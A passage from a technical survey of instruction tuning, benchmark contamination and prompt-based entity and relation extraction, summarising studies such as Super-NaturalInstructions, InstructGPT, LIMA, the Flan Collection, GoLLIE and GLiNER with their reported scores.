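(The paper gives two figures for GPT-5.2 on fixed phrases.) Neither of the two standard benchmarks that Camassa and Shiller checked predicted the results on fixed phrases, so the differences had little to do with general ability. Follow-up tests on three models suggested that repetition was the main problem. One-word answers that depended on the question gave way about as easily as fixed phrases, while varied sentences on a set topic held up at least as well as the other longer answers.

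Following the examples may not always be a mistake here. The user keeps asking questions without objecting to the replies, so a person might also conclude that the original request no longer applied. But Claude Opus 4.6's response depended heavily on the content of the phrase. It followed 87% of instructions to give a true or pro-helpfulness statement, such as "The earth is round", when the examples showed the opposite. When Camassa and Shiller swapped the two, it followed only 6%. The model was therefore using the meaning of the text, but its trained preferences usually determined the answer, whether they favored the instruction or the examples.

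Camassa and Shiller tested two models with reasoning before answering, and it helped both. On fixed phrases, it raised the score of Hermes-4, a model with 70 billion weights, from 2% to 68%. In some of the remaining failures, Hermes-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should follow the instruction but still answered with the repeated phrase.

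## 2022 to 2026: Larger instruction collections and fewer unseen tasks

FLAN and T0 were experiments on transfer, so their designers kept whole kinds of task out of training and tested the models on those. Instruction tuning has since become an ordinary stage in building a language model, and a developer who wants a useful model has little reason to leave any task out. This makes it harder to find a task that a model hasn't practised, and to tell whether a good zero-shot score shows transfer.

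### From 61 tasks to 1,836

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the 61 tasks of Natural Instructions to 1,616, covering 76 types of task and 55 languages. Its 88 contributors adapted existing datasets, reused intermediate steps from crowdsourcing projects, or made up tasks such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has a definition, averaging about 57 words, and a few correct and incorrect examples.

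For testing, they held out 12 types of task, comprising 119 tasks in English and 35 in other languages. They also dropped any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English experiments. Without this rule, a model could practise writing questions about some passages and then face a supposedly new task built on the same passages.

The resulting model, Tk-Instruct, is a T5 with 11 billion weights. On the English test tasks, it scored 9.9 points higher on word overlap with the reference answers than InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, which is 16 times larger. Part of the lead may come from matching the style of the reference answers, because Tk-Instruct had trained on hundreds of tasks from the same collection, while InstructGPT had only the prompt to show it what the answers should look like. But human judges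 rated Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference for 77% of the test items.

Later in 2022, Google researchers merged FLAN's data, an extended version of T0's, Super-NaturalInstructions and some sets of reasoning, dialogue and programming tasks into a collection of 1,836 tasks. They tuned T5 and PaLM on it to make Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. The largest Flan-PaLM has 540 billion weights, and Flan-T5 comes in five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems. The growth from FLAN's 62 datasets to 1,836 tasks is smaller than it looks, because each group counted tasks differently and one dataset can yield several tasks.

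*The Flan Collection* measured how the extra tasks affected T5's scores. Scores on MMLU, a knowledge test held out from training, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same amount. Scores on tasks in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell a little, though larger models peaked later and fell less.

The researchers also tested how to write the training prompts. They found that training on zero-shot prompts improved few-shot results, and vice versa. Most earlier collections had aimed at only one of the two, and the researchers had expected a trade-off from mixing them. Zero-shot scores clearly improved when as few as 5% of the training prompts included demonstrations. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent for a T5 with 3 billion weights.

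| Training data | Zero-shot | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Full 2022 collection | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without prompts containing demonstrations | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Without reversed tasks (such as writing a question for an answer) | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| FLAN's data from 2021 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| T0's data, extended | 46.1 | 34.1 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 31.1 |

A model trained only on zero-shot prompts did worse when its prompt contained demonstrations than when it didn't. *The Flan Collection* slightly overstated its results when it concluded that training on a mixture of zero-shot and few-shot prompts improves performance in every setting. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, the model scored 26.2% zero-shot when trained on the mixture and 27.6% when trained without the few-shot prompts.

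### Academic tasks and customers' requests

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, instead built OpenAI's InstructGPT mainly from prompts that customers had typed into the company's online test page. Hired labellers wrote good answers to such prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples. The labellers then ranked alternative answers to other prompts, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3 towards answers that the second model scored highly.

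To compare with InstructGPT, OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and on T0's. All three models had 175 billion weights, and the test prompts came from customers whose prompts weren't in the training data. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answer to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time, each plus or minus four percentage points.

Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons for this. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these two made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, and classification alone 3.5%. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Academic datasets also rarely have inputs as varied as those of real users.

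Reinforcement learning explains only part of InstructGPT's lead. A GPT-3 trained only on the labellers' written answers also did much better than the academic versions, which won 29.8% (FLAN) and 26.8% (T0) of their comparisons with it. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from training on the same kind of prompt as the test. Conversely, Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT on academic tasks after training on academic tasks. Neither comparison shows that one collection is better in general, and Ouyang and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of data.

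InstructGPT did show some transfer to languages other than English, which were a tiny part of its tuning data. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began the story. Ouyang and colleagues picked such examples by hand and didn't measure how often the model succeeded. They also noted that it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

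### How much tuning a model needs

GPT-3's extra story assignments suggest that a base model may be able to write the story but treats the request as text to continue. If so, a small amount of tuning should be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 prompts and answers. They selected 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

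Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use.

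A thousand examples can't contain much knowledge, so the first half of the hypothesis is convincing for the kinds of request Zhou and colleagues tested. The comparison with GPT-4 is less impressive than it sounds, because the 43% includes ties and GPT-4's answer won the other 57%. The test prompts also weren't very far from the training prompts. Of the 50 they inspected, 43 had a training example with a related format. On 20 prompts with no such example, LIMA met the requirements 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the original 50. That result is encouraging, though 20 is a small sample.

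In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two models with 7 billion weights each on LIMA's answers without the instructions, which they called "response tuning". Another language model then compared each model's answers to new instructions with those of the same model after normal instruction tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama 2, one of the two models, won 43.3% of the time after response tuning and 2.4% with no tuning.

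Their explanation is that a base model can already match answers to requests. It gives the right answer a higher probability than an answer to some other request:

$$p(\text{its own answer}\mid\text{instruction})>p(\text{another answer}\mid\text{instruction})$$

This held for 80.4% of the pairs tested with untuned Llama 2 and 77.4% with the instruction-tuned version. However, text that isn't an answer at all can be more probable than either.

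Suppose the prompt is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". To use invented numbers, a base model assigns a probability of 0.01 to a further request ("Give me a recipe for cake"), 0.0001 to a tiramisu recipe and 0.000001 to a letter of complaint. It will write the further request. If response tuning makes every answer-like text 1,000 times as probable relative to the rest, the recipe becomes ten times as probable as the further request, and the letter remains much less probable than the recipe. The model now follows the instruction, although the tuning did not teach it to connect recipes with requests for them.

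Hewitt and colleagues also trained the models on instructions and answers for a single narrow task. The table gives win rates, in per cent, against models trained with ordinary instruction tuning.

| Tuning data | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA's answers without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
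| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained only to write poems could write a recipe or a biography when asked. Even three handwritten rules had a similar effect on Llama 2 without further training. The rules slowly raised the probability of ending the text, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should". With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons.

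One possible explanation is that the models had already trained on instructions during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama 2, whose data is not public, but OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any instruction data, and its results were similar. But ordinary web text contains many questions with answers, so both models had already trained on that pattern. The test also counted a relevant, readable answer as instruction following. Unlike Farajidizaji and Raina's test, it didn't measure whether a model would follow an instruction that goes against its usual behavior.

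These results agree with Kung and Peng's finding that a model tuned on stripped-down definitions does almost as well as one tuned on full ones. They also make it harder to interpret a good zero-shot score as evidence of transfer between tasks, because tuning on one task may only have brought out an ability the model learned in pretraining that also applies to another.

### Instruction data in 2025 and 2026

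Developers have gone beyond 1,000 examples. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes InstructGPT's recipe, instruction tuning followed by training on preferences, as the early standard, and reports that later developers added more rounds, more methods and data written by other models. Most companies say little about their training data, so the best evidence comes from open projects.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released all the data for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the models go through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, to which the developers deliberately added instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning. Instruction tuning comes next, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers and by reinforcement learning. The developers call the model before instruction tuning a base model, although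 its training data already included instructions.

The contents of instruction collections have moved closer to what users ask for. The Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) were trained on about 874 million tokens of instruction data, of which 80.1% is "general instruction following". Translation, which had its own cluster in FLAN, makes up 0.7% and summarisation 0.03%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists tool use, software engineering and tasks that take many steps, alongside role-playing and creative writing. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a large collection even for a model with 0.3 billion weights, meant to run on users' own devices. It contains 3.16 million examples, which the developers sort into 1,511 categories.

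Some collections include training data that comes with a test, though not the test questions themselves. *Instella* (2025) reports tuning on 2.3 million pairs of instructions and answers, some of them from MMLU's training set. In *BYOD* (2026), 18% of a million examples are multiple-choice questions, and 73% of those come from MMLU's training data, which is about one example in eight overall. The developers removed exact copies of test prompts, so this isn't cheating, but the model's MMLU score doesn't measure how it handles a new kind of task.

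### Copies of the test questions

Researchers first worried about a simpler problem, that a model might have seen the test questions and their answers. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tried to remove all overlap between the training text and the tests, but a bug left some of it in. Training the model again would have cost too much, so they measured the effect afterwards. They flagged every test item that shared a 13-word sequence with the training text, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter than 13 words. They then compared GPT-3's score on the remaining "clean" items with its score on the full test.

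For a quarter of the tests, they flagged more than half of the items. Most scores hardly changed, because many of the flags were false alarms. In three reading tests, including QuAC, they had flagged over 90% of the items, but in every case they inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions and answers. In the reversed-words test, the matches were often palindromes such as "kayak".

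The results on Winograd and PIQA were less reassuring. The training text contained 132 of the 273 Winograd questions in some format, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the clean ones. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it scored three points lower on the clean questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that these questions were harder, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop.

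The same difficulty affects the whole method. If another test's clean questions happened to be easier, they could hide an advantage from memorisation. Brown and colleagues thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel out so exactly on so many tests, which seems right. The search's larger limitation was that it could find only shared wording. It would miss a paraphrased question, or other examples of the same task, which can teach a model the task without revealing any test answer. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of the subject that paraphrases are still a problem for such checks.

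### Datasets from before and after training

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) looked for this second kind of exposure. They used "task contamination" to mean that a model's training data contains examples of the task, whether or not they come from the test. Since most training data is secret, they relied on the datasets' release dates. A model can't have trained on a dataset released after its developers collected its training data, so if exposure matters, models should do better on datasets released before then.

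They tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets. In 56 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was newer than the model's training data. Models beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, significantly more often on datasets released before their training data was collected.

Li and Flanigan also asked the models to produce training examples for each task. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo could do this for all nine of the older datasets. After the researchers excluded the newer datasets for which a model could produce examples, 51 model-dataset pairs remained. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairs.

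The 51 pairs are a poor sample of what the models could do, so that result may not hold for language models in general. More than half of the pairs involve the four models with the oldest training data (two early versions of GPT-3 and two open models of the same period). The five pairs that Li and Flanigan set aside all involve the three newest OpenAI models in the study. Their check for contamination didn't require the examples that a model produced to match real ones, so a capable model could have made them up from a general idea of the task. In that case, the check would have removed some of the best models from the count. All 12 models came out by March 2023, so the result doesn't show what later models can do with a new task.

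The comparison by date is better evidence, because it also held when Li and Flanigan looked at the models individually. They acknowledged that newer datasets might be harder. After leaving out tasks known to be hard for language models, they found that a fine-tuned model's accuracy on the remaining datasets had no relation to their age (R² = 0.001). The newer datasets could still be harder for a prompted model, since fine-tuning teaches a model what the labels mean. Several of them are specialised, such as one on the validity of statements in wills and one on US central bank policy. Such tasks may be no harder than sentiment analysis for a model with training examples but much harder for one with only a short prompt.

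One of their findings is hard to explain by dataset difficulty alone. Between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, accuracy rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. General progress in following instructions should have raised accuracy on both.

They also searched the small tuning sets of two LLaMA-based models, Alpaca and Vicuna, for examples of each task. Alpaca's set contained eight examples of sentiment classification, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on SST-2. Vicuna's set contained 33 examples resembling RTE, and Vicuna gained 10.6 points on RTE. But Alpaca gained 24.2 points on CREPE, a test of questions with false assumptions, without any examples of that task in its set, so a gain doesn't have to come from exposure to the task.

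### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave every model the same exposure instead of trying to detect it, then checked whether the differences between models disappeared. By "training on the test task" they mean any use of knowledge about a test in training, such as adding instruction data or choosing pretraining text by its effect on test scores. They don't regard this as misconduct, and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

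They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that time, developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. The researchers then fitted an equation to the accuracy *A* of each model:

$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

Here *C* is the amount of pretraining computation, *c<sub>e</sub>* is the point on the logarithmic scale where models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computation. In a hypothetical test with four answer choices, *r* is 0.25. If accuracy rises by 0.10 for every tenfold increase beyond 10²² operations, an older model with 10²⁴ operations should score 0.45. With a *θ* of 0.07, a newer one should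 score 0.52.

*θ* was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this, *θ* fell to 0.5 points on both tests. The tuning improved older models a great deal but newer ones only a little, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training.

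They also reproduced the gap using only the older models, by tuning copies of them on the same data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, much as the newer models had outscored the older ones. Tuning both groups removed the gap again.

The most informative experiment had the models answer the same questions in cloze form, by scoring each answer as a continuation, and as multiple choice, by picking a letter from a list. The table gives the difference between newer and older models in percentage points.

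| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8–7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Memorised test questions can't easily explain this pattern, since the questions are the same in both versions. For the same amount of computation, the newer models were better at choosing from a lettered list but didn't seem to contain more knowledge. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found other evidence that these are separate skills. The model it followed through training could reliably complete sentences and fill in blanks after 70,000 steps, answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and judge whether a statement is true only much later.

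The case is weaker for GSM8K, because brief tuning on multiple-choice questions mostly teaches a format, but tuning on 200 million tokens of mathematics problems can teach mathematics. If the newer models had become better at reasoning, the tuning might have hidden the difference by teaching the older ones the same skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also acknowledge that drawing causal conclusions from their comparison requires assumptions, since they didn't control how the models were pretrained. The study compares models at equal computation, so its results are consistent with models knowing more when they are trained with more computation.

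Their results are also relevant to "emergence", the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. The older models' MMLU scores stayed near 25% until about 10²² operations, the scale of a model with 6.9 billion weights, and then rose. With tuning on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of a model with 410 million weights. The smaller models evidently had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it in that format. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also found that fine-tuning makes abilities appear in weaker models than they otherwise would.

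Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them, and using cloze questions when the aim is to measure knowledge. The tuning makes the comparison fairer, but the results no longer measure zero-shot transfer, because every model has been trained on the task. Measuring transfer requires knowing what was in the training data, which is possible with a fully open model. For one set of experiments, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning on a set of problems after removing any overlap with the earlier training data. They cite work on other models in which rewards unrelated to the right answer raised scores as much as correct rewards did, apparently because the models had already been trained on the test.

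Checks for copied questions have become more thorough since GPT-3. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a search can catch a paraphrased test question, but it isn't meant to detect training on many different questions of the same type, which is how many developers now prepare their models for MMLU.

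## 2017 to 2026: Extracting names, relations and events by prompt

In most of the tests so far, a model chooses one label from a list. In information extraction, the answer is an unknown number of passages from a text. The model must find where each one begins and ends and give it a type. In "Turing obtained his PhD from Princeton", named entity recognition means marking "Turing" as a person and "Princeton" as an organisation. Relation extraction adds that Turing studied at Princeton. Event extraction would record the award of a degree, with Turing and Princeton as its participants.

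Rank classification doesn't work directly here, because there is no short list of allowed answers to score. A span is an unbroken run of words, and even these six words contain 21 of them. If each span can have one of four types or none, there are about 477 trillion possible answers, although a rule against overlapping spans excludes most of them. Nearly all spans should get no type, so a model that assigns types slightly too often will make many errors.

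### A question for each relation

*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) turned each relation into a question, such as "Where did Turing study?" for "educated at". If the model answers "Princeton", it has found both the fact and the span of text that answers the question.

Their network, which is older than BERT, gives each word a probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. The probability of the span from word *i* to word *j* is the product of the two:

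$$P(i,j)=p^{\text{start}}_i\;p^{\text{end}}_j$$

Because many questions have no answer in the sentence, Levy and colleagues added an extra position that stands for "no answer". Suppose "Princeton" has a probability of 0.7 as the start and 0.8 as the end, and the extra position has 0.2 and 0.1. The product is 0.56 for "Princeton" and 0.02 for the extra position, so the model returns "Princeton". For "Who did Turing marry?", the extra position should have the higher product.

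Crowd workers wrote questions for each relation rather than for each fact, which kept the cost to about $1,250. They wrote 1,192 question templates for 120 relations, and combining these with Wikipedia sentences gave over 30 million examples.

Extraction tests usually report F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall *R* (the share of the right answers that it found):

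$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model scored about 90 on familiar relations with new people or things. On 24 held-out relations, it scored 41.1 when given three questions for each case. A version given only the relation's name scored 33.4, and one given an arbitrary code scored 4.3, so the model clearly used the words. But when Levy and colleagues inspected 60 answerable cases, the main clue was the kind of answer slightly more often than the relation. If a sentence mentions only one place, a model can often answer a "where" question correctly just by picking out a place.

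### A sentence for each span

*Template-Based Named Entity Recognition Using BART* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2021) brought back rank classification by scoring every span separately. For each span, the program writes sentences such as "Princeton is a location entity" and "Princeton is an organization entity", plus "Princeton is not a named entity". BART, fine-tuned on such sentences, computes the total log-likelihood of each one given the original text, and the program chooses the sentence with the highest score. If it labels both "Princeton" and "from Princeton" as entities, it keeps the one with the higher score.

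With four types, each span needs five scores, so the Turing sentence needs 105. Cui and colleagues considered only spans of up to eight words. A sentence of *n* words has 8*n* − 28 such spans if *n* is at least eight, so a 40-word sentence has 292 spans and needs 1,460 scores.

The wording of the template also had a large effect. On development data from CoNLL 2003, a standard set of news stories, F1 was 95.3 with "is a … entity" and 76.8 with "should be tagged as".

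With ten labelled examples per type on MIT Movie, a dataset about films, the template method scored 37.3, compared with 25.2 for BERT with a new output layer. This advantage may not be reliable. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared the same two methods on their own samples of ten examples per type in *Template-free Prompt Tuning for Few-shot NER*. The template method scored 49.3 and BERT 50.6.

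Ma and colleagues proposed a method that labels a whole sentence in one pass, making it up to 1,930 times faster than scoring templates. They trained the model to predict a typical name, such as "John", in place of each person's name and to repeat the ordinary words. With five examples per type on CoNLL 2003, the method scored 49.6, compared with 43.0 for templates and 41.9 for BERT. With fifty examples per type, the three methods were within a point of each other. PET's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning similarly shrank with more data.

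### A hypothesis for each relation

Yin and colleagues had classified texts by turning labels into hypotheses for an NLI model. *Label Verbalization and Entailment for Effective Zero- and Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (Sainz, Lopez de Lacalle and colleagues, 2021) did the same with relations. The sentence about Turing becomes the premise, and the hypothesis is "Turing studied in Princeton", which follows the template for schools attended in *Learning with Silver Standard Data for Zero-shot Relation Extraction* (2022).

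Some templates fit several relations. "Was born in", for example, could introduce a city or a country, so each relation also has a list of allowed entity types. Write *δ<sub>r</sub>* = 1 if the types fit relation *r* and 0 if they don't. The relation's score is the highest entailment probability among its templates *T<sub>r</sub>*:

$$P_r=\delta_r\,\max_{t\in T_r}P(\text{entailment}\mid x,\,h_t)$$

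Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the hypothesis made from template *t*. If no relation passes a cut-off, the program outputs "no relation". Writing the templates took less than 15 minutes per relation.

This is an easier task than Cui and colleagues' because the dataset, TACRED, supplies the two entities and their types. The hard part is recognising that no relation holds, which is the right answer for about four in five of TACRED's training examples. When a relation did hold, the zero-shot system scored 85.6 at naming it, compared with 92.2 after full training. It scored 59.5 at deciding whether there was any relation, compared with 77.8 after full training.

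With a cut-off of 0.5, the best overall F1 was 57.8. Choosing the cut-off on 227 labelled examples raised it to 62.8. Sainz and colleagues still called this zero-shot because the model's weights hadn't changed, but Perez and colleagues would call it tuned. The approach had its largest advantage over conventional systems when there was little training data. With 1% of the training set, it scored 63.7, while the best conventional system scored 17.0.

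### Writing out the whole answer

A generative model can return any number of items in one call. It can copy the sentence and mark the names, as in "[Turing PERSON] obtained his PhD from [Princeton ORGANISATION]", or produce a list in a data format such as JSON. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) compared five output formats by fine-tuning eight open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. On two general datasets, F1 averaged 91.9 with brackets in the text, 90.8 with a JSON list grouped by type, and 53.9 with a JSON list that gave character positions.

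In the last format, a model has to write that "Princeton" runs from character 29 to 38. It can identify the name correctly and still be marked wrong because it miscounted. A list without positions avoids this problem but is ambiguous when the same name occurs twice.

### GoLLIE: putting the annotators' rules in the prompt

The name of a type doesn't fully define it. The news dataset ACE05 counts pronouns as persons, so "his" in the Turing sentence would be a person, but CoNLL 2003 doesn't count pronouns. Human annotators learn such rules from written guidelines, and Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model to follow such guidelines in *GoLLIE*.

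They started from Code-LLaMA, a model for programming, and wrote the prompts as Python code. Each type is a class, with its definition and a few typical examples in the comments. The model completes the code with a list such as `[Person(span="Turing"), Organization(span="Princeton")]`. To make the model rely less on familiar class names, they sometimes replaced a name with a placeholder such as "LABEL_1" or left out a class during training.

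GoLLIE was trained mainly on news and biomedical text and tested on datasets from other fields. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 55.3 F1 with guidelines, while a version trained and tested without them averaged 42.3. The 34-billion-weight GoLLIE reached 57.2. On datasets used in training, guidelines made almost no difference (73.0 with them and 73.3 without), presumably because the model had already learned the rules from the training examples.

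The gain varied greatly between types:

| Type | Guideline, shortened | F1 without guidelines | F1 with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Titles of films, books and songs, fictional characters, languages | 13.6 | 69.1 |
| Writer | Someone who creates literary works | 4.2 | 65.1 |
| Political party | An organisation that competes in elections | 11.2 | 34.9 |
| Scientist | Someone who studies or is expert in a natural science | 2.1 | 5.8 |

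GoLLIE often labelled scientists as "person", a type that the science dataset reserves for people who are not scientists. It also labelled political parties as organisations, as its training data had done. The guidelines often, but not reliably, got the model to use the dataset's definition of a label instead of the everyday meaning.

The test also drew on labelled data, so it wasn't purely zero-shot. Where a dataset had no public guidelines, experts wrote them after seeing labelled development data, and some of the typical examples came from the dataset's training set. Removing those examples lowered the average from 55.3 to 49.9, so they account for a good part of the 13-point gain.

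The results for events were mixed. On CASIE, a set of reports on cybercrime, guidelines raised the score for detecting events from 33.9 to 59.3. On WikiEvents, which shares many of its types with the training data, the score fell from 47.5 to 43.0. Scores for finding an event's participants rose by only 2.1 points on CASIE and 0.3 on WikiEvents.

### GLiNER: matching types to spans

Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*, went back to scoring spans but did it in a single pass. The input is a list of type names followed by the text. A small model that uses context on both sides produces a vector **q**<sub>t</sub> for each type *t* and a vector **s**<sub>ij</sub> for each span of up to 12 words. The probability that they match is

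$$\phi(i,j,t)=\sigma(\mathbf{s}_{ij}^{\top}\mathbf{q}_t),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the product of the vectors is 3 for "Turing" and "person" and −2 for "Turing" and "organisation", the probabilities of a match are 0.95 and 0.12. The program discards any match with a probability of 0.5 or less, then takes the highest-scoring spans that don't overlap.

GLiNER was trained on 44,889 passages in which ChatGPT had marked entities of about 13,000 types. Its largest version, with 0.3 billion weights, averaged 60.9 on seven datasets from other fields, compared with about 58 for the 7-billion-weight GoLLIE and 47.5 for ChatGPT. That is impressive for such a small model, although some of the test types had probably appeared in its large set of training types.

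On a broader collection of 20 datasets, GLiNER scored much lower zero-shot, with only a list of type names (47.8), than after training on the datasets' labelled examples (82.9). *GLiNER multi-task* (Stepanov and Shtopko, 2024) later extended the design to relations and other tasks.

### Prompted models and fine-tuned extractors in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT scored 36.5 on those 20 datasets in 2023, about 46 points below the fine-tuned GLiNER. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) found almost no gap on legal text. It compared prompted models with XLM-R, an older masked model fine-tuned on 2,110 sentences. The models had to find seven kinds of reference in documents such as UN resolutions and court judgments. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. "Soft law" means non-binding texts such as declarations and action plans.

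| Type of reference | GPT-5.5, zero-shot | GPT-5.5, five demonstrations | Claude Opus 4.6, five demonstrations | XLM-R, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions ("Article 2") | 87.8 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 94.1 |
| Treaties | 81.6 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| Case citations | 60.6 | 62.2 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| Soft law | 44.1 | 55.0 | 70.8 | 42.3 |
| All seven types | 82.7 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 84.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage because it drafted the labels that human annotators then corrected, and 89.6% of the final spans were unchanged from its drafts. GPT-5.5 gives a fairer comparison, and its lead over XLM-R with demonstrations was only 1.2 points. The zero-shot GLiNER scored 24.3, but it received only the type names, while the other prompted models got a full glossary. Some case citations were also far longer than GLiNER's 12-word limit.

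With the glossary in the prompt but no demonstrations, Opus 4.6 scored only 17.5 on soft law. Adding five demonstrations, which Skura and colleagues had picked by hand to show the difficult distinctions between labels, raised the score to 70.8. The test set has only 37 soft-law references, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the written definition alone was evidently not enough.

Fine-tuning still has a large advantage for smaller models. All eight that Zhan and colleagues tested did far worse with five demonstrations than after fine-tuning. Once fine-tuned, the best one scored 93.9 on CoNLL 2003, just above the best specialised system's 93.6. On GENIA, a set of biomedical texts in which one name can contain another, the best scored 79.7, compared with 83.8 for a specialised system. Replacing the type names with the letters A to D during fine-tuning hardly changed the scores on CoNLL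 2003, so meaningful labels weren't necessary with about 14,000 training sentences.

Two studies of medical text compared only fine-tuned models, and the generative ones did better. In *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025), three generative models scored 88.6 to 89.8 at finding clinical concepts, while the best encoder, a BERT-type model, scored 86.6. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026), which used 113 types of entity, all eight generative models with at least 13 billion weights beat both BERT systems when allowed long enough outputs.

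For relations, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with under a billion weights rival the largest general models used zero-shot. The evidence on events is older. GoLLIE scored 72.2 at detecting events in ACE05, which was in its training data, but only 59.3 and 43.0 on the two event datasets that were not. Those datasets may be harder, so training may not explain the whole difference.

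### Typical errors

Zhan and colleagues classified the errors of two fine-tuned systems on CoNLL 2003: BERT-MRC, which is based on BERT, and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of each system's total errors.

| Error | Example | BERT-MRC | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed item | No label for the player Marcello Cuttitta | 45.5 | 13.7 |
| Wrong type | "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location | 29.0 | 38.2 |
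| Label on ordinary text | "Super 12", a rugby competition, which the dataset leaves unlabelled | 11.1 | 25.2 |
| Wrong boundary | "defender Joceyln Angloma" instead of the name alone | 14.4 | 22.9 |

The model made the "Permian" error by using the word's familiar sense, whereas CoNLL's guidelines put adjectives formed from names under "miscellaneous". "Super 12" is hardly a mistake, since it is the name of something.

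A generative model can also return a string that isn't in the text, for example by adding "Milan" when the text mentions only the football club Inter. *Padārtha* (2026), a test on classical Sanskrit, counts this as a separate kind of error. Neither of Zhan and colleagues' two systems made this error, and GLiNER can't because it only selects spans from the text. A program can catch many of these errors by searching the text for each string the model returns.

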